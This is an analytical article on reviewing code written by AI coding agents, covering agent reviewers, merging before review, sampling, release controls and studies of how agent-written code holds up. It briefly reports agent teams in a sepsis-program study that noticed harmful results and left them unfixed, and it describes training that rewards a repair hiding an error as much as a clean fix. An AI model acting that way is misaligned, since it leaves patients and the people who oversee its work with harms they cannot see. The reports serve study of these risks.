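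Yang and colleagues tried the same idea with real bugs and found no advantage in mixing models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3 percent of the bugs. Combining three of its reviews raised the figure to 60.8 percent, and combining reviews by three different models raised it to 59.8 percent. If three reviewers each missed 42.7 percent of the bugs independently, together they would miss about 8 percent, but both combinations missed about 40 percent. Another agent merged the three reviews and may have dropped some correct findings, though this probably cannot explain a gap that large. Asking one model for a fuller list of findings helped more and cost about a quarter as much as either combination.

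A model's bias towards its own work is a separate problem from overlap. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge the same action differently when it appears to be their own, with the largest effect on incorrect code and harmful actions. However, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias when models could accept proven corrections to their own drafts. Reviewing in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code, may reduce this bias but doesn't change the model's training. In Song's data, a new session brought no significant improvement.

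OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and has checked whether this weakens the review. Authors changed the code in response to 46 percent of Codex's comments on pull requests that Codex had written, compared with 53 percent on pull requests that humans had written. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But these percentages cover only the comments Codex made, so they would not reflect a fault it missed both as author and as reviewer. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this directly.

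### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Agents in a team can also notice a fault and leave it alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95 percent meant treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

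Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, wrote programs that caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs the same model wrote alone. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and no more than about 5 for the two least capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview's teams were only 3 points worse than the single agent.

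Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts to find out why the sepsis teams did badly. The teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd may fail to help. This explanation fit the results of the news task less well.

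Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a single agent, the safety lead, that was responsible for the finished program and could change any file.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks involved choosing between conflicting goals rather than finding bugs. Still, a group of specialised reviewers could fail in a similar way. One agent might find no security holes in the shop's new checkout and another might find no logic errors, without either having tried to buy anything. The shop could avoid this by making one agent responsible for placing a complete test order and letting it block the merge if the order fails.

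## Merging first and reading afterwards

Agent reviewers and automated checks miss some faults that a person would notice. People can still look for these faults after the merge, and teams do this in three ways. With deferred review, someone has to read every change, but after it merges. With sampling, people read some of the merged changes and draw conclusions about the rest. With periodic reading, people read a whole area of the program, such as all the payment code, regardless of which changes produced it.

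### Apache's commit-then-review

In 1998, the developers of the Apache web server adopted commit-then-review, a policy under which a trusted developer merges a change immediately and the others read it afterwards. Under the older policy, review-then-commit, a change waited for approval before it was merged. A presentation slide, *Commit-then-Review 1998*, lists their reasons for the switch: the main developers' time was fragmented, reviews did not coincide with the hours when people worked, and some people contributed much more than others.

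According to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary*, anyone with the right to merge code can veto a change that has already been merged. The veto needs a valid technical reason, but it forces a revert and nobody can outvote it. The foundation concedes that merging first may let more bugs through than review-then-commit does, because review isn't mandatory.

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) compared the two policies using years of email from six large projects. Four of the projects used both policies: Apache, the version-control program Subversion, the operating system FreeBSD and the desktop software KDE. Every merge automatically sent the diff to a mailing list, and Rigby and colleagues counted a change as reviewed if it drew a reply. The table gives the range of the projects' medians.

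| | Review before merge (six projects) | Review after merge (four projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
| Time to last reply | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Issues discussed per review | 1 to 2 | 1 |

They also adjusted for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and people's experience. They estimated that reviews after merge were 37 to 78 percent shorter than reviews before merge in the same project, and raised 23 to 37 percent fewer issues. They counted any comment placed under a piece of quoted code as an "issue", including questions and mistaken objections. Reviewers may have let small matters go once the code was merged, or the trusted authors' code may have had less to criticise in ways that the adjustment for experience didn't capture.

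One Apache developer feared the policy would turn into "commit-then-whatever". To test this, Rigby and colleagues checked whether reviews kept pace with merges in busy months. They did in Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD, where the correlation between merges and reviews ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In KDE it was only 0.16, perhaps because some of its many subprojects didn't use the policy.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Only 8 percent of merged changes at Apache and 3 percent at KDE drew a reply. The Apache Software Foundation's principle is that "silence gives assent", but silence can also mean that nobody read the change. If reviewers had always read only half of the changes, the number of replies would still have risen and fallen with the number of merges.

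Apache also differed from a team with coding agents. It merged about nine changes a day, and the people involved typically had years of experience on the project. The most active 5 percent of reviewers took part in 72 percent of its post-merge reviews.

### Promised reviews that never happen

Deferring a review doesn't make it shorter. A team that receives 80 changes a week and can review 60 falls behind by 20 a week whether it reviews before or after merge. Authors complain when a backlog keeps their work from merging, but nobody is waiting on a review that happens after merge, so the team can have more than a thousand unread changes after a year without a complaint.

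Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, had this kind of trouble long before coding agents. Its developers could mark a change "TBR" and merge it before the named reviewer had read it. Chromium's rules still required the reviewer to read the change and the author to address any comments in a follow-up. They also prohibited using TBR just because a reviewer was slow.

Abd-El-Malek (2013) complained on Chromium's mailing list that several recent changes had landed without a review. He accepted TBR for a few purposes, such as reverts and repairs to a broken build, but not for changes that the author considered too simple to need review. Chromium later announced a service, planned for late 2020, that would file a bug report whenever a change landed with only its author's approval. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that the review software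 blocked self-approval altogether from 2021. These sources don't give a rate of missed reviews, but they show that a large project stopped trusting developers to get their changes reviewed and began enforcing it.

A team can at least keep unread changes visible. Phabricator's *Audit User Guide* describes a tool for review after merge that gives each change a status, such as "Not Audited", "Approved" or "Concern Raised". A team could then refuse to publish a release while any high-risk change in it is still "Not Audited", so reviewers would again have a deadline. It could also reduce the number of changes awaiting review, as Meta does by using RADAR to waive some of the later reviews.

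Reviewers also lose leverage after a merge. Phorge, the successor to Phabricator, calls review before publication "significantly more powerful" than an audit afterwards. Before the merge, the author needs the reviewer's approval to finish the task, but afterwards the reviewer has to persuade an author who has moved on to come back. Apache's veto solves this for serious faults, but few people would use a veto over a confusing design. Coding agents reduce the problem, because a reader who dislikes a merged change can have an agent rewrite it without persuading anyone.

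### OpenAI's repository with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that made human review optional. In late August 2025, three engineers started with an empty repository and a rule that they would write no code themselves. OpenAI's agent, Codex, wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the tools for releasing it. After five months, the team had grown to seven, and the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product.

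Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But he says that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself, because he had to break each task into pieces the early models could manage and build the tools they lacked.

It was never realistic to read all the code carefully. Fagan's limit in the 1970s was about 600 lines a day, and at that pace a team of four inspectors would need more than six years to read a million lines.

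A typical change starts when an engineer describes a task. Codex writes the code, runs its own copy of the app to test it, gets reviews from other agents and revises the code until they approve it. It often then merges the pull request itself. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails only intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that corrections take little effort and waiting loses a lot of time. Whether that justification holds depends on how much harm a fault can do before someone corrects it.

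At first, the agent that wrote the code accepted every comment from the agent reviewers, and some pull requests went through repeated revisions without finishing. The team told the reviewers to favour merging and report only fairly serious problems, and let the authoring agent postpone or reject comments. The agents could then finish, but this conflicts with the arithmetic of false alarms: an agent reviewer should report more of its doubtful findings when no person will read the code. The team therefore depends more on people noticing problems later.

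Much of the control comes from rules about structure. The team divided each area of the product into layers and allowed dependencies between layers in one direction only. For example, the code that stores data cannot rely on the code that draws the screen. Linters written by Codex enforce this, along with limits on file size and rules for naming. Their error messages explain how to fix the problem, so the agent gets the instruction when it breaks a rule. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers.

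Even so, the code got worse in ways the rules didn't cover, because Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". At the time, the team was merging about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so each engineer had about 27 minutes on Friday for each of that week's pull requests.

This didn't scale, so the team wrote down its "golden principles", such as using a shared helper function instead of writing another copy, and checking the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. Agents now regularly scan the repository for code that departs from these principles, update a quality grade for each area and open small pull requests to clean it up. Lopopolo says people can review most of these in under a minute. Agents therefore do nearly all of this periodic reading.

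Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, published a later account in June 2026, the podcast *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week*. It describes a process in which a person gives each proposed cleanup a thumbs up or down, and the next scan takes those verdicts into account. The podcast also explains that the engineers came to trust code they hadn't read because they had little choice. When the third engineer joined, pull requests increased faster than the team could review them.

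Tessl reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. The 3.5 is probably meant to be a daily figure, as it is in Lopopolo's own article. At 3.5 a week each, it would have taken about 20 engineers to merge 1,500 pull requests in five months. If 70 a week is right, output rose about fourfold, from 17.5 a week, and reviewing all 70 on a Friday would leave less than seven minutes for each.

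### Turning one finding into a rule

"Most of the human review is post merge at this point," Lopopolo said in an April interview with Latent Space, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. He can run as many agents as he is willing to pay for, so the only scarce resource is "synchronous human attention", the time when a person must be present for work to continue. Reviewing code after merge still takes attention, but agents don't have to wait for the review.

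The "0% human review" in the episode's headline overstates what Lopopolo describes. He sometimes glances at a diff before letting it through. Symphony, the team's system for managing agents, can also send a finished pull request to a person for a quick yes or no. If the answer is no, Symphony deletes the work and has an agent start again, and the engineers try to work out what the agent was missing.

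Lopopolo compares his position to leading an organisation of 500 people. A leader at that level cannot follow every pull request, so he reads a representative sample and infers where the teams are struggling. The main purpose is to find out what the agents don't know, which matters much more than correcting the sampled changes.

Lopopolo's example of what happens next involves a missing timeout. An alert from the running product revealed it, but a fault that someone found by reading the code could be handled the same way. He asked Codex to add the timeout and to change the team's reliability document to require one on every network call. Coding agents and agent reviewers both work from that document. His talk *Harness Engineering* also describes a linter rule that rejects any network call without a timeout and retries.

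At the online shop, the same lesson would end up in three places, each with its own gap:

| Where the lesson goes | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability document | Tells coding agents to set a timeout on every network call | An agent overlooks it |
| Linter rule | Rejects a call that has no timeout | It accepts a timeout of 2,000 seconds |
| Reviewer instruction | Has an agent check whether each timeout is reasonable | The agent has no data on how fast the courier's server responds |

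A rule can also spread a mistake. If the shop's linter required retries on every network call, agents would add them to payments, where a retry can charge the customer twice. They would also add them at every layer between the customer and the database, and the attempts would multiply as in Amazon's example. One of Latent Space's hosts worried about this, because a rule applies everywhere and permanently, and its author may not have thought of the exceptions. Lopopolo answered that the agents' instructions allow them to push back. This helps with a document or a review comment, but a linter rejects whatever matches its pattern, so someone has to write the exception into the rule.

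Lopopolo does not think the approach applies everywhere, and he described the conditions under which the team works. The codebase was new, so there was no older system to break. The product is a desktop app, and merged code doesn't go straight to users. A person prepares each release, and a person must approve a smoke test (a quick check that the main functions work) before the app goes out. The team isn't building infrastructure that must almost never fail.

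The online shop would meet few of these conditions. If it releases every merge within minutes, customers will run into a bad timeout long before anyone reads the code. OpenAI's evidence is also thin on the most important point. Lopopolo gives no rate of defects or incidents, and his employer sells Codex.

### What a sample can and cannot find

Suppose that a share p of merged changes contains a fault and that someone reads n changes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is faulty is:

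1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of changes are faulty, a reader of 60 changes has a 45 percent chance of coming across a fault. For a 95 percent chance, the reader needs 299. The numbers change quickly with how common the problem is:

| Share of changes with the problem | Chance that 60 changes include it | Changes to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
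| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the reader recognises every fault. If 1 percent of changes are faulty, a reader who notices only half of the faults has a 26 percent chance of finding at least one after reading 60 changes, and needs to read 598 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Sampling is therefore good for finding common problems but not rare ones. If agents write their own copy of an existing helper function in a fifth of their changes, a reviewer who spends an afternoon reading changes will almost certainly notice. The same reviewer will probably miss the one change in a thousand that lets customers see each other's orders. To be 95 percent sure of finding a problem that rare, someone would have to read about 3,000 changes, roughly twice as many as OpenAI's team merged in its first five months.

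Finding one fault also doesn't remove the others. If 15 of 1,500 changes are faulty, a sample of 299 contains three of them on average, and the other 12 stay in the program. Turning findings into rules is therefore important. If all 15 faults are missing timeouts, a linter can find the other 12 in seconds. But if the three in the sample are unrelated mistakes in logic, the reader can fix them and still know little about where the rest are.

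A clean sample proves less than people tend to think. If 4.9 percent of all changes were faulty, someone who read a sample of 60 would still find nothing wrong about one time in 20. Among 1,500 changes, 4.9 percent is about 73 faulty ones.

The sample has to be random for any of this to hold. An engineer who reads only the changes that colleagues mention will misjudge how common a problem is. But reading some high-risk changes as well makes faults easier to find. Suppose a risk score as good as the one Meta describes put 60 percent of the faulty changes into the riskiest tenth. In that tenth, 6 percent of changes would be faulty, and a random sample of 60 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. A team that read only risky changes would never see its agents' habits in ordinary work, so it makes sense to divide the reading time between random and risky changes.

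### Faults that later code depends on

Other changes are merged after a faulty one before anyone reviews it. At Apache's rate of nine merges a day, a four-hour delay in review would allow one or two more. If seven engineers each merged 70 pull requests a week, around the clock, there would be about 12 more in four hours and 490 in a week.

Some of those changes will rely on the faulty code. Suppose that on Monday an agent merges a function for the shop that returns delivery prices without tax, although the request said to include it. By Friday, three other agents have used the function, noticed that the totals were too low and added the tax in their own code. The person who reads Monday's change on Friday can see the mistake immediately. Before the merge, she could have fixed it by changing one line, but if she corrects only the function now, the shop will charge tax twice in three places.

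Agents can make this worse by imitating existing code. Codex repeats the patterns it finds, so a poor solution that stays in the repository for a week can appear in new code that never calls the original. Lopopolo gives this as a reason to run the cleanup agents often, so that they catch a bad pattern within a day.

Reading a whole area of the code catches this kind of damage better than reading changes one by one. Each of the three added taxes looks sensible in its own diff, but someone who reads all the delivery code in one sitting will see the same tax calculation three times and ask why. A team could use quality grades like OpenAI's to decide which area to read next, although an agent that overlooks a fault will also grade its area too highly. Periodic reading also keeps at least one person familiar with how the area works, which matters when something breaks that the agents cannot repair.

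The weakness of periodic reading is that it can find faults late. If the shop's code has 12 areas and someone reads one a month, a fault can sit in the payment code for nearly a year. Periodic reading works best alongside prompt review of the riskiest changes.

### Horthy's case for reading every line

Dex Horthy's company, HumanLayer, stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025 and later resumed. In his conference talk *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) describes what went wrong. Eventually a problem came up that an agent couldn't solve, however it was prompted. Someone then had to search through a codebase that nobody had read for three months, while the site was down and users were angry.

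Horthy blames the way developers train coding models, and he doesn't think a better harness can make up for it. In his simplified account, a model tries the same problem many times. A grader discards any changes the model made to the test files, runs both the old tests and a hidden set of new ones, and gives a reward of one if everything passes and zero if anything fails. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A clean repair and a clumsy one that hides the error earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the clean one.

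Bad design causes problems months later, when a change in one part of the program breaks three others. By then the training run is over, and nobody can easily trace the problems to the original design decision. Horthy also doubts that agent reviewers can solve this problem, because a model that knew what good code looks like would probably write it in the first place. He thinks they can raise the minimum quality of code but not the maximum.

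He admits he cannot prove the central claim, that models make codebases worse over time, because no good benchmark measures it. He cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which heavy AI use was associated with 54 percent more bugs per developer and 31.3 percent more pull requests merged without review. These are correlations, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer at firms that adopted agents.

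Two of the Faros figures are also hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent, but monthly incidents rose by 57.9 percent. If both figures described the same teams in the same way, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that output went up. The two averages may cover different groups, but the larger figure deserves caution until someone explains the difference.

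Although Lopopolo set out his position before Horthy's talk, it includes an answer to the argument about training. His team doesn't expect the model to write well-structured code unprompted. In Lopopolo's example, an agent first builds a working screen without regard to structure. A linter then rejects it with an instruction to split it into smaller parts, and the agent does so. A model can thus improve on its first attempt if something points out the fault. Yang and colleagues' tests, in which agents found many bugs that human reviewers had missed, also suggest that recognising a problem and avoiding it are separate skills.

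This answer works only for problems that somebody has already noticed. A person had to see the oversized screens and decide they were a problem before anyone could write the rule. If people stopped reading altogether, new rules would depend on alerts, user complaints and whatever the agents flagged, and none of these reliably reveals a design that will be hard to change next year. Horthy's objection is therefore much stronger against StrongDM, whose rules forbid people to review code, than against a team that reads a sample every week.

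The two companies' experiences are also hard to compare because their circumstances differed. HumanLayer ran a live site with the models of mid-2025. OpenAI's team had a desktop app, a person to approve each release, and newer models every few months. Horthy estimates that agents begin to struggle with a codebase after three to six months. By June, OpenAI's repository was more than nine months old and its output was still rising, which is evidence against a fixed limit of that kind. But rising output doesn't show that the code is maintainable. Lopopolo says his team doesn't yet know how the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over years, and in April he still found that the most difficult restructuring took more of his time than anything else.

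For now, Horthy recommends reading every line and making the reading easier. Small changes can go straight to an agent. For larger ones, people first agree on what the product should do, then how its systems fit together, then the main functions and how they call one another, and then the order in which to build and test the parts. He estimates that 30 minutes of this planning can save hours of review, because the reviewer only has to check that the code follows decisions the team has already made. His estimate is based on experience, not a controlled comparison, and HumanLayer sells software for this kind of planning.

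Lopopolo agrees with part of this. In his talk, he warns that approving a plan without reading it can commit an agent to bad instructions, and he wants a person to carefully review any plan that will govern the work. He and Horthy still disagree about whether someone should also read all the code. A company could gather its own evidence by giving agents the same kind of task every few months, such as adding a new delivery company to the shop, and recording how many files they have to change and how often something unrelated breaks.

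## Limiting the damage after merge

A team that merges before reading needs other ways to stop a fault before it reaches many customers. The shop's two-second timeout can show how they work. Suppose that the courier's server takes longer than two seconds for 4 percent of requests, and that the checkout then fails. The shop handles 20,000 checkouts a day, and 1 percent of them fail anyway for ordinary reasons. (All figures about the shop in this section are invented.)

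### From merge to automatic revert

The developer merges the timeout behind a feature switch, a setting that controls whether the running program uses the new code. While the switch is off, the checkout works as before and the fault harms nobody. Staff then turn the switch on for themselves and place 12 test orders. There is a 54 percent chance that all 12 succeed.

The shop next begins a staged release by turning the switch on for 1 percent of customers, who make about 200 checkouts a day. It compares their checkout failure rate with that of customers on the old version during the same hours. A problem at the card company would raise failures in both groups, but a team that watched only the new version might blame the timeout.

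Of the 200 checkouts, about 10 now fail instead of the usual 2. If the shop sets an alert at 7 failures, the fault will trigger it on nearly nine days in ten, while a harmless change would trigger it about one day in 200. A program can respond to the alert by turning the switch off, which takes seconds. Without a switch, it can put the previous version back on the servers. An agent or a developer then merges a revert so that the next release doesn't bring the fault back. In one day the shop has lost about 8 orders to the fault, instead of the 800 it would have lost in a full release.

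These controls can miss the timeout too. If the courier is slow only on Friday evenings and the shop tests on a Tuesday, the two groups will look the same and the shop will release the change to everyone. Rare faults are also hard to detect. A fault that breaks 1 checkout in 1,000 adds one failure every five days at the 1 percent stage. After full release it adds 20 a day to a total of about 200, which normally varies by about 14 either way.

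Returning to the old version can also fail, for example if the new version has stored orders in a format the old one can't read. Switches also need upkeep, because ten independent on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations and nobody tests them all.

More merges mean more work for all of these controls. If the share of bad changes stays the same, twice as many merges require twice as many rollbacks. At Spotify, the number of changes merged each month more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to roll back releases.

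### Faults that raise no alarm

An alert works only if the fault changes something that the team measures. Suppose an agent leaves the tax out of the shop's delivery prices. Every checkout still succeeds, and customers may complete more orders because delivery is cheaper, so the faulty version could look better in the comparison. If the missing tax is $2 an order and an accountant notices after 30 days, the shop has failed to collect $1.2 million. Reverting the change stops the loss from growing, but the shop still owes the uncollected tax.

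A security hole can be even harder to notice. Suppose a new page lets any customer see another's order by changing the order number in the web address. Nothing fails or slows down, and the first sign may be an angry customer or a blackmail demand. A staged release gives little protection against this because it limits how many people receive the new code but not how much data the code can reach. One attacker among the first 1 percent of customers could copy everyone's orders.

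A team can build alerts for some of these faults, for example by comparing the tax it collects each day with the tax it expects, but somebody has to think of the fault first. The request for the delivery change mentions tax, so a person who reads the two together has a fair chance of noticing the omission without an alert.

### When merging first pays

Lopopolo defends his OpenAI team's light checks before merge by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produces few changes.

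Let p be the chance that a change is faulty and d the chance that a reader would catch the fault. A team that merges first pays the cost of a fault after merge whenever there is one. A team that reads first always pays for waiting. It pays the lower cost of a repair before merge if the reader catches the fault, and the full cost if the reader misses it. Merging first is therefore cheaper when:

cost of waiting > p × d × (cost of the fault after merge − cost before merge)

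For example, if p is 5 percent, d is 50 percent and a repair before merge costs $100, a fault that would cost $2,000 after merge gives a threshold of $47.50. Merging first is worthwhile whenever waiting costs more than that. If the fault would cost $200,000 after merge, the threshold rises to about $5,000. It can therefore make sense to merge one change before review and hold another, even when both seem equally likely to be faulty.

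Release controls strengthen the case for merging before review because they lower the cost of a fault after merge. Suppose each order lost to the timeout costs the shop $25 and the repair takes $300 of an engineer's time. One day of the fault costs $20,300 with a full release, but $500 if the alert stops it at the 1 percent stage. With the same p and d, the threshold falls from $505 to $10. The threshold hardly changes for the missing tax, because no alert goes off and the shop soon widens the release.

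Rare disasters also raise the average cost of a fault, so a team that hasn't had one will set its threshold too low. If 99 faults in 100 cost $2,000 and one costs $200,000, the average is $3,980 and the threshold should be $97. A team that has seen only the $2,000 faults will set it at about half that.

The harm done by waiting for review before merge depends mostly on how busy the codebase is. Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, quotes Anthropic's figures of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. At the September rate, a change that waits an hour has to fit with some 1,250 others that merged in the meantime. For a team that merges nine changes a day, an hour's wait rarely matters. Waiting also delays the feature for the customer, and the review takes time that would be saved if merging first meant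 that nobody ever read the change. But nobody pays an agent a salary while it waits, and its developer can start another task, so waiting may do less harm than it seems.

Lopopolo's claim is plausible for his own product, an internal beta with hundreds of users, where a person approves a smoke test before each release. Even there, his engineers spent a fifth of their week on corrections until agents took over most of the cleanup. The claim is weakest for faults that nobody notices quickly and for changes whose effects can't be reversed.

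### Changes that a revert cannot undo

A revert restores the code, but the code may already have done something outside the codebase:

| What the change did | What is left after a revert |
|---|---|
| Deleted customers' data | The data is gone, apart from what the last backup holds |
| Leaked a password or key | Anyone who copied it can use it until the team issues a new one |
| Charged customers or sent money | The shop can refund its customers, but money sent to the wrong person may never come back |
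| Published an interface that other companies' programs use | Those programs break if the interface disappears |

For such changes, a person should usually check the work before it takes effect, which isn't always at merge. Code that deletes old orders does nothing until it runs, so someone can still read it between merge and release. A password leaks as soon as the author uploads a branch containing it to a public repository, before a reviewer has seen the pull request. Only a scan that runs on the author's machine or blocks the upload is early enough to prevent the leak.

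A team can also make some of these changes reversible. The shop could mark old orders as deleted and hide them for 30 days before it erases them. It could run a new payment rule alongside the old one for a week and compare the amounts without charging anyone under the new rule. Both precautions give a slow reviewer time to catch a mistake before it does harm.

### What happens to agents' code after merge

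To use the rule, a team needs some idea of how often agents' merged code is faulty. Researchers have looked for signs of this in public projects, mainly in reverts, later fixes and how long lines go unchanged, but their results conflict.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author | Share reverted within 90 days | Difference from people |
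|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | Lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | Not significant |
| Cursor | 11.4% | Not significant |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | Not significant |
| Devin | 14.5% | Higher |

The differences between agents are larger than the difference between agents and people, but they don't show which agents are better. Developers choose which agent gets which task, and Kraishan acknowledges that easy tasks may explain a low rate. The projects also differ. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, and about 70 percent of the agents' pull requests in the full collection came from other projects.

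The measure is also rough. Kraishan searched later commits to the pull request's most-changed file for messages that read like a revert. In a busy file, a commit with such a message may have undone somebody else's change. This could be one reason the human rate is twice the 5.39 percent that Intercom reports for its engineers.

Reverts are only the most visible kind of correction. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and classified the later commits that changed or removed them. Overall, agents' lines were changed at about the same rate as people's, but corrective commits, mostly bug fixes, changed agents' lines at a 49 percent higher rate. That estimate is imprecise, since the data fit anything from a 5 to a 112 percent higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of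 agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's. People made more than half of those fixes to agents' lines.

A third group, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, looked for pull requests that fixed a recently merged one. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the odds that a merged pull request needed such a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. If 10 percent of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15 percent of agent pull requests would. The agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote the fix in 69.6 percent of cases, so much of this extra work may take people little time.

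Rahman, Begoug and Shihab then tested how much such results depend on the researchers' methods. They analyzed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, each with a different combination of reasonable choices. Lines from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human lines. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed or removed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project, only 3 did, no more than chance would produce.

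Their earlier work shows how much one choice about which code to count can change a result. Some pull requests copy in whole libraries written elsewhere, and a later update replaces every line of the copy at once. By the end of the study, 50.3 percent of human lines had changed when these copies were included, compared with 30.1 percent when they were excluded.

They also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and likewise found no significant difference in how soon lines changed. But whether agents' code appeared to need more fixes depended on how they decided which commits were fixes. The 49 percent is therefore a reason for caution, but it isn't settled. Survival is also an ambiguous measure, since a line may last for years because it is right or because nobody dares to touch it.

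### Does skipping review lead to more repair work?

Xia and Miller's study comes closest of these to testing the effect of merging without review. They compared projects by the share of merged pull requests that had no recorded review. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the rate at which agent-written lines changed, relative to the rate for human-written lines in the same project, was about 6 percent higher.

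This is weak evidence that review prevents faults. The range that fits Xia and Miller's data runs from almost zero to about 12 percent, and all six project characteristics they tested explain only 6 percent of the variation between projects. The outcome also includes every kind of change to a line, such as new features, not only repairs. A team in a hurry may skip reviews and rewrite its code often, without one causing the other. Xia and Miller describe the result as an association, and finding the cause would require assigning changes to review at random.

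RADAR's low incident and revert rates at Meta suggest the opposite, but they have the same problem, because RADAR selects safer changes. Neither result gives a team a usable value for d, the chance that a reader would have caught the fault.

### DORA's findings on instability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied a related question at the level of whole organisations. It defines instability by the change fail rate, which is the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, which is the share that are unplanned and follow an incident. These measures are closer to customers' experience than the survival of lines of code.

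In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2 percent more instability and 1.5 percent less throughput (the speed and volume of releases). DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, found that throughput and instability both rose with AI adoption. Google Cloud attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes in organisations without strong automated tests and fast feedback.

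That explanation fits the queues and missed faults found in the studies of review, but the survey can't confirm it. DORA asked people only once about their AI use and their releases, and adjusted for differences in their circumstances. Organisations under pressure to release quickly might still adopt AI sooner and also break more things. The answers are also self-reported. Because 61 percent of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, the survey provides little evidence about agents that open and merge their own pull requests.

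DORA's newest figures come from a May 2026 report on the financial return from AI. In that report's model, the change fail rate rises from 5 to 6 percent after adoption, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). At those rates, a company that began with 100 releases a month and then released a third more often would go from 5 failures a month to 8. The post also reports a 242 percent rise in incidents per pull request, which appears to be the doubtful Faros AI figure that Horthy cites. Coelho reports that Google has decided to stop running the annual survey, so better survey data may not come soon.

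### Amazon's outages

In the first week of March 2026, Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents. In one, customers could not check out, see their account details or view prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what followed, drawing on internal documents that the Financial Times and CNBC obtained.

An Amazon briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI that lacked established safeguards. The Financial Times reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. It also reported,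 in The Decoder's summary, that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon rejects much of this. It says the outages were unrelated to each other, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, by its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

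The two accounts conflict less than they seem to on the causes, because the note described a trend since the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covers one week's outages. They do conflict on the approval rule. Roytburg adds that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff to expect "controlled friction" in releases to the most critical parts of the shop. A stricter process for all changes to critical systems, whether written by people or AI, would be consistent with both that message and Amazon's denial. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has published no data that would let outsiders check the causes.

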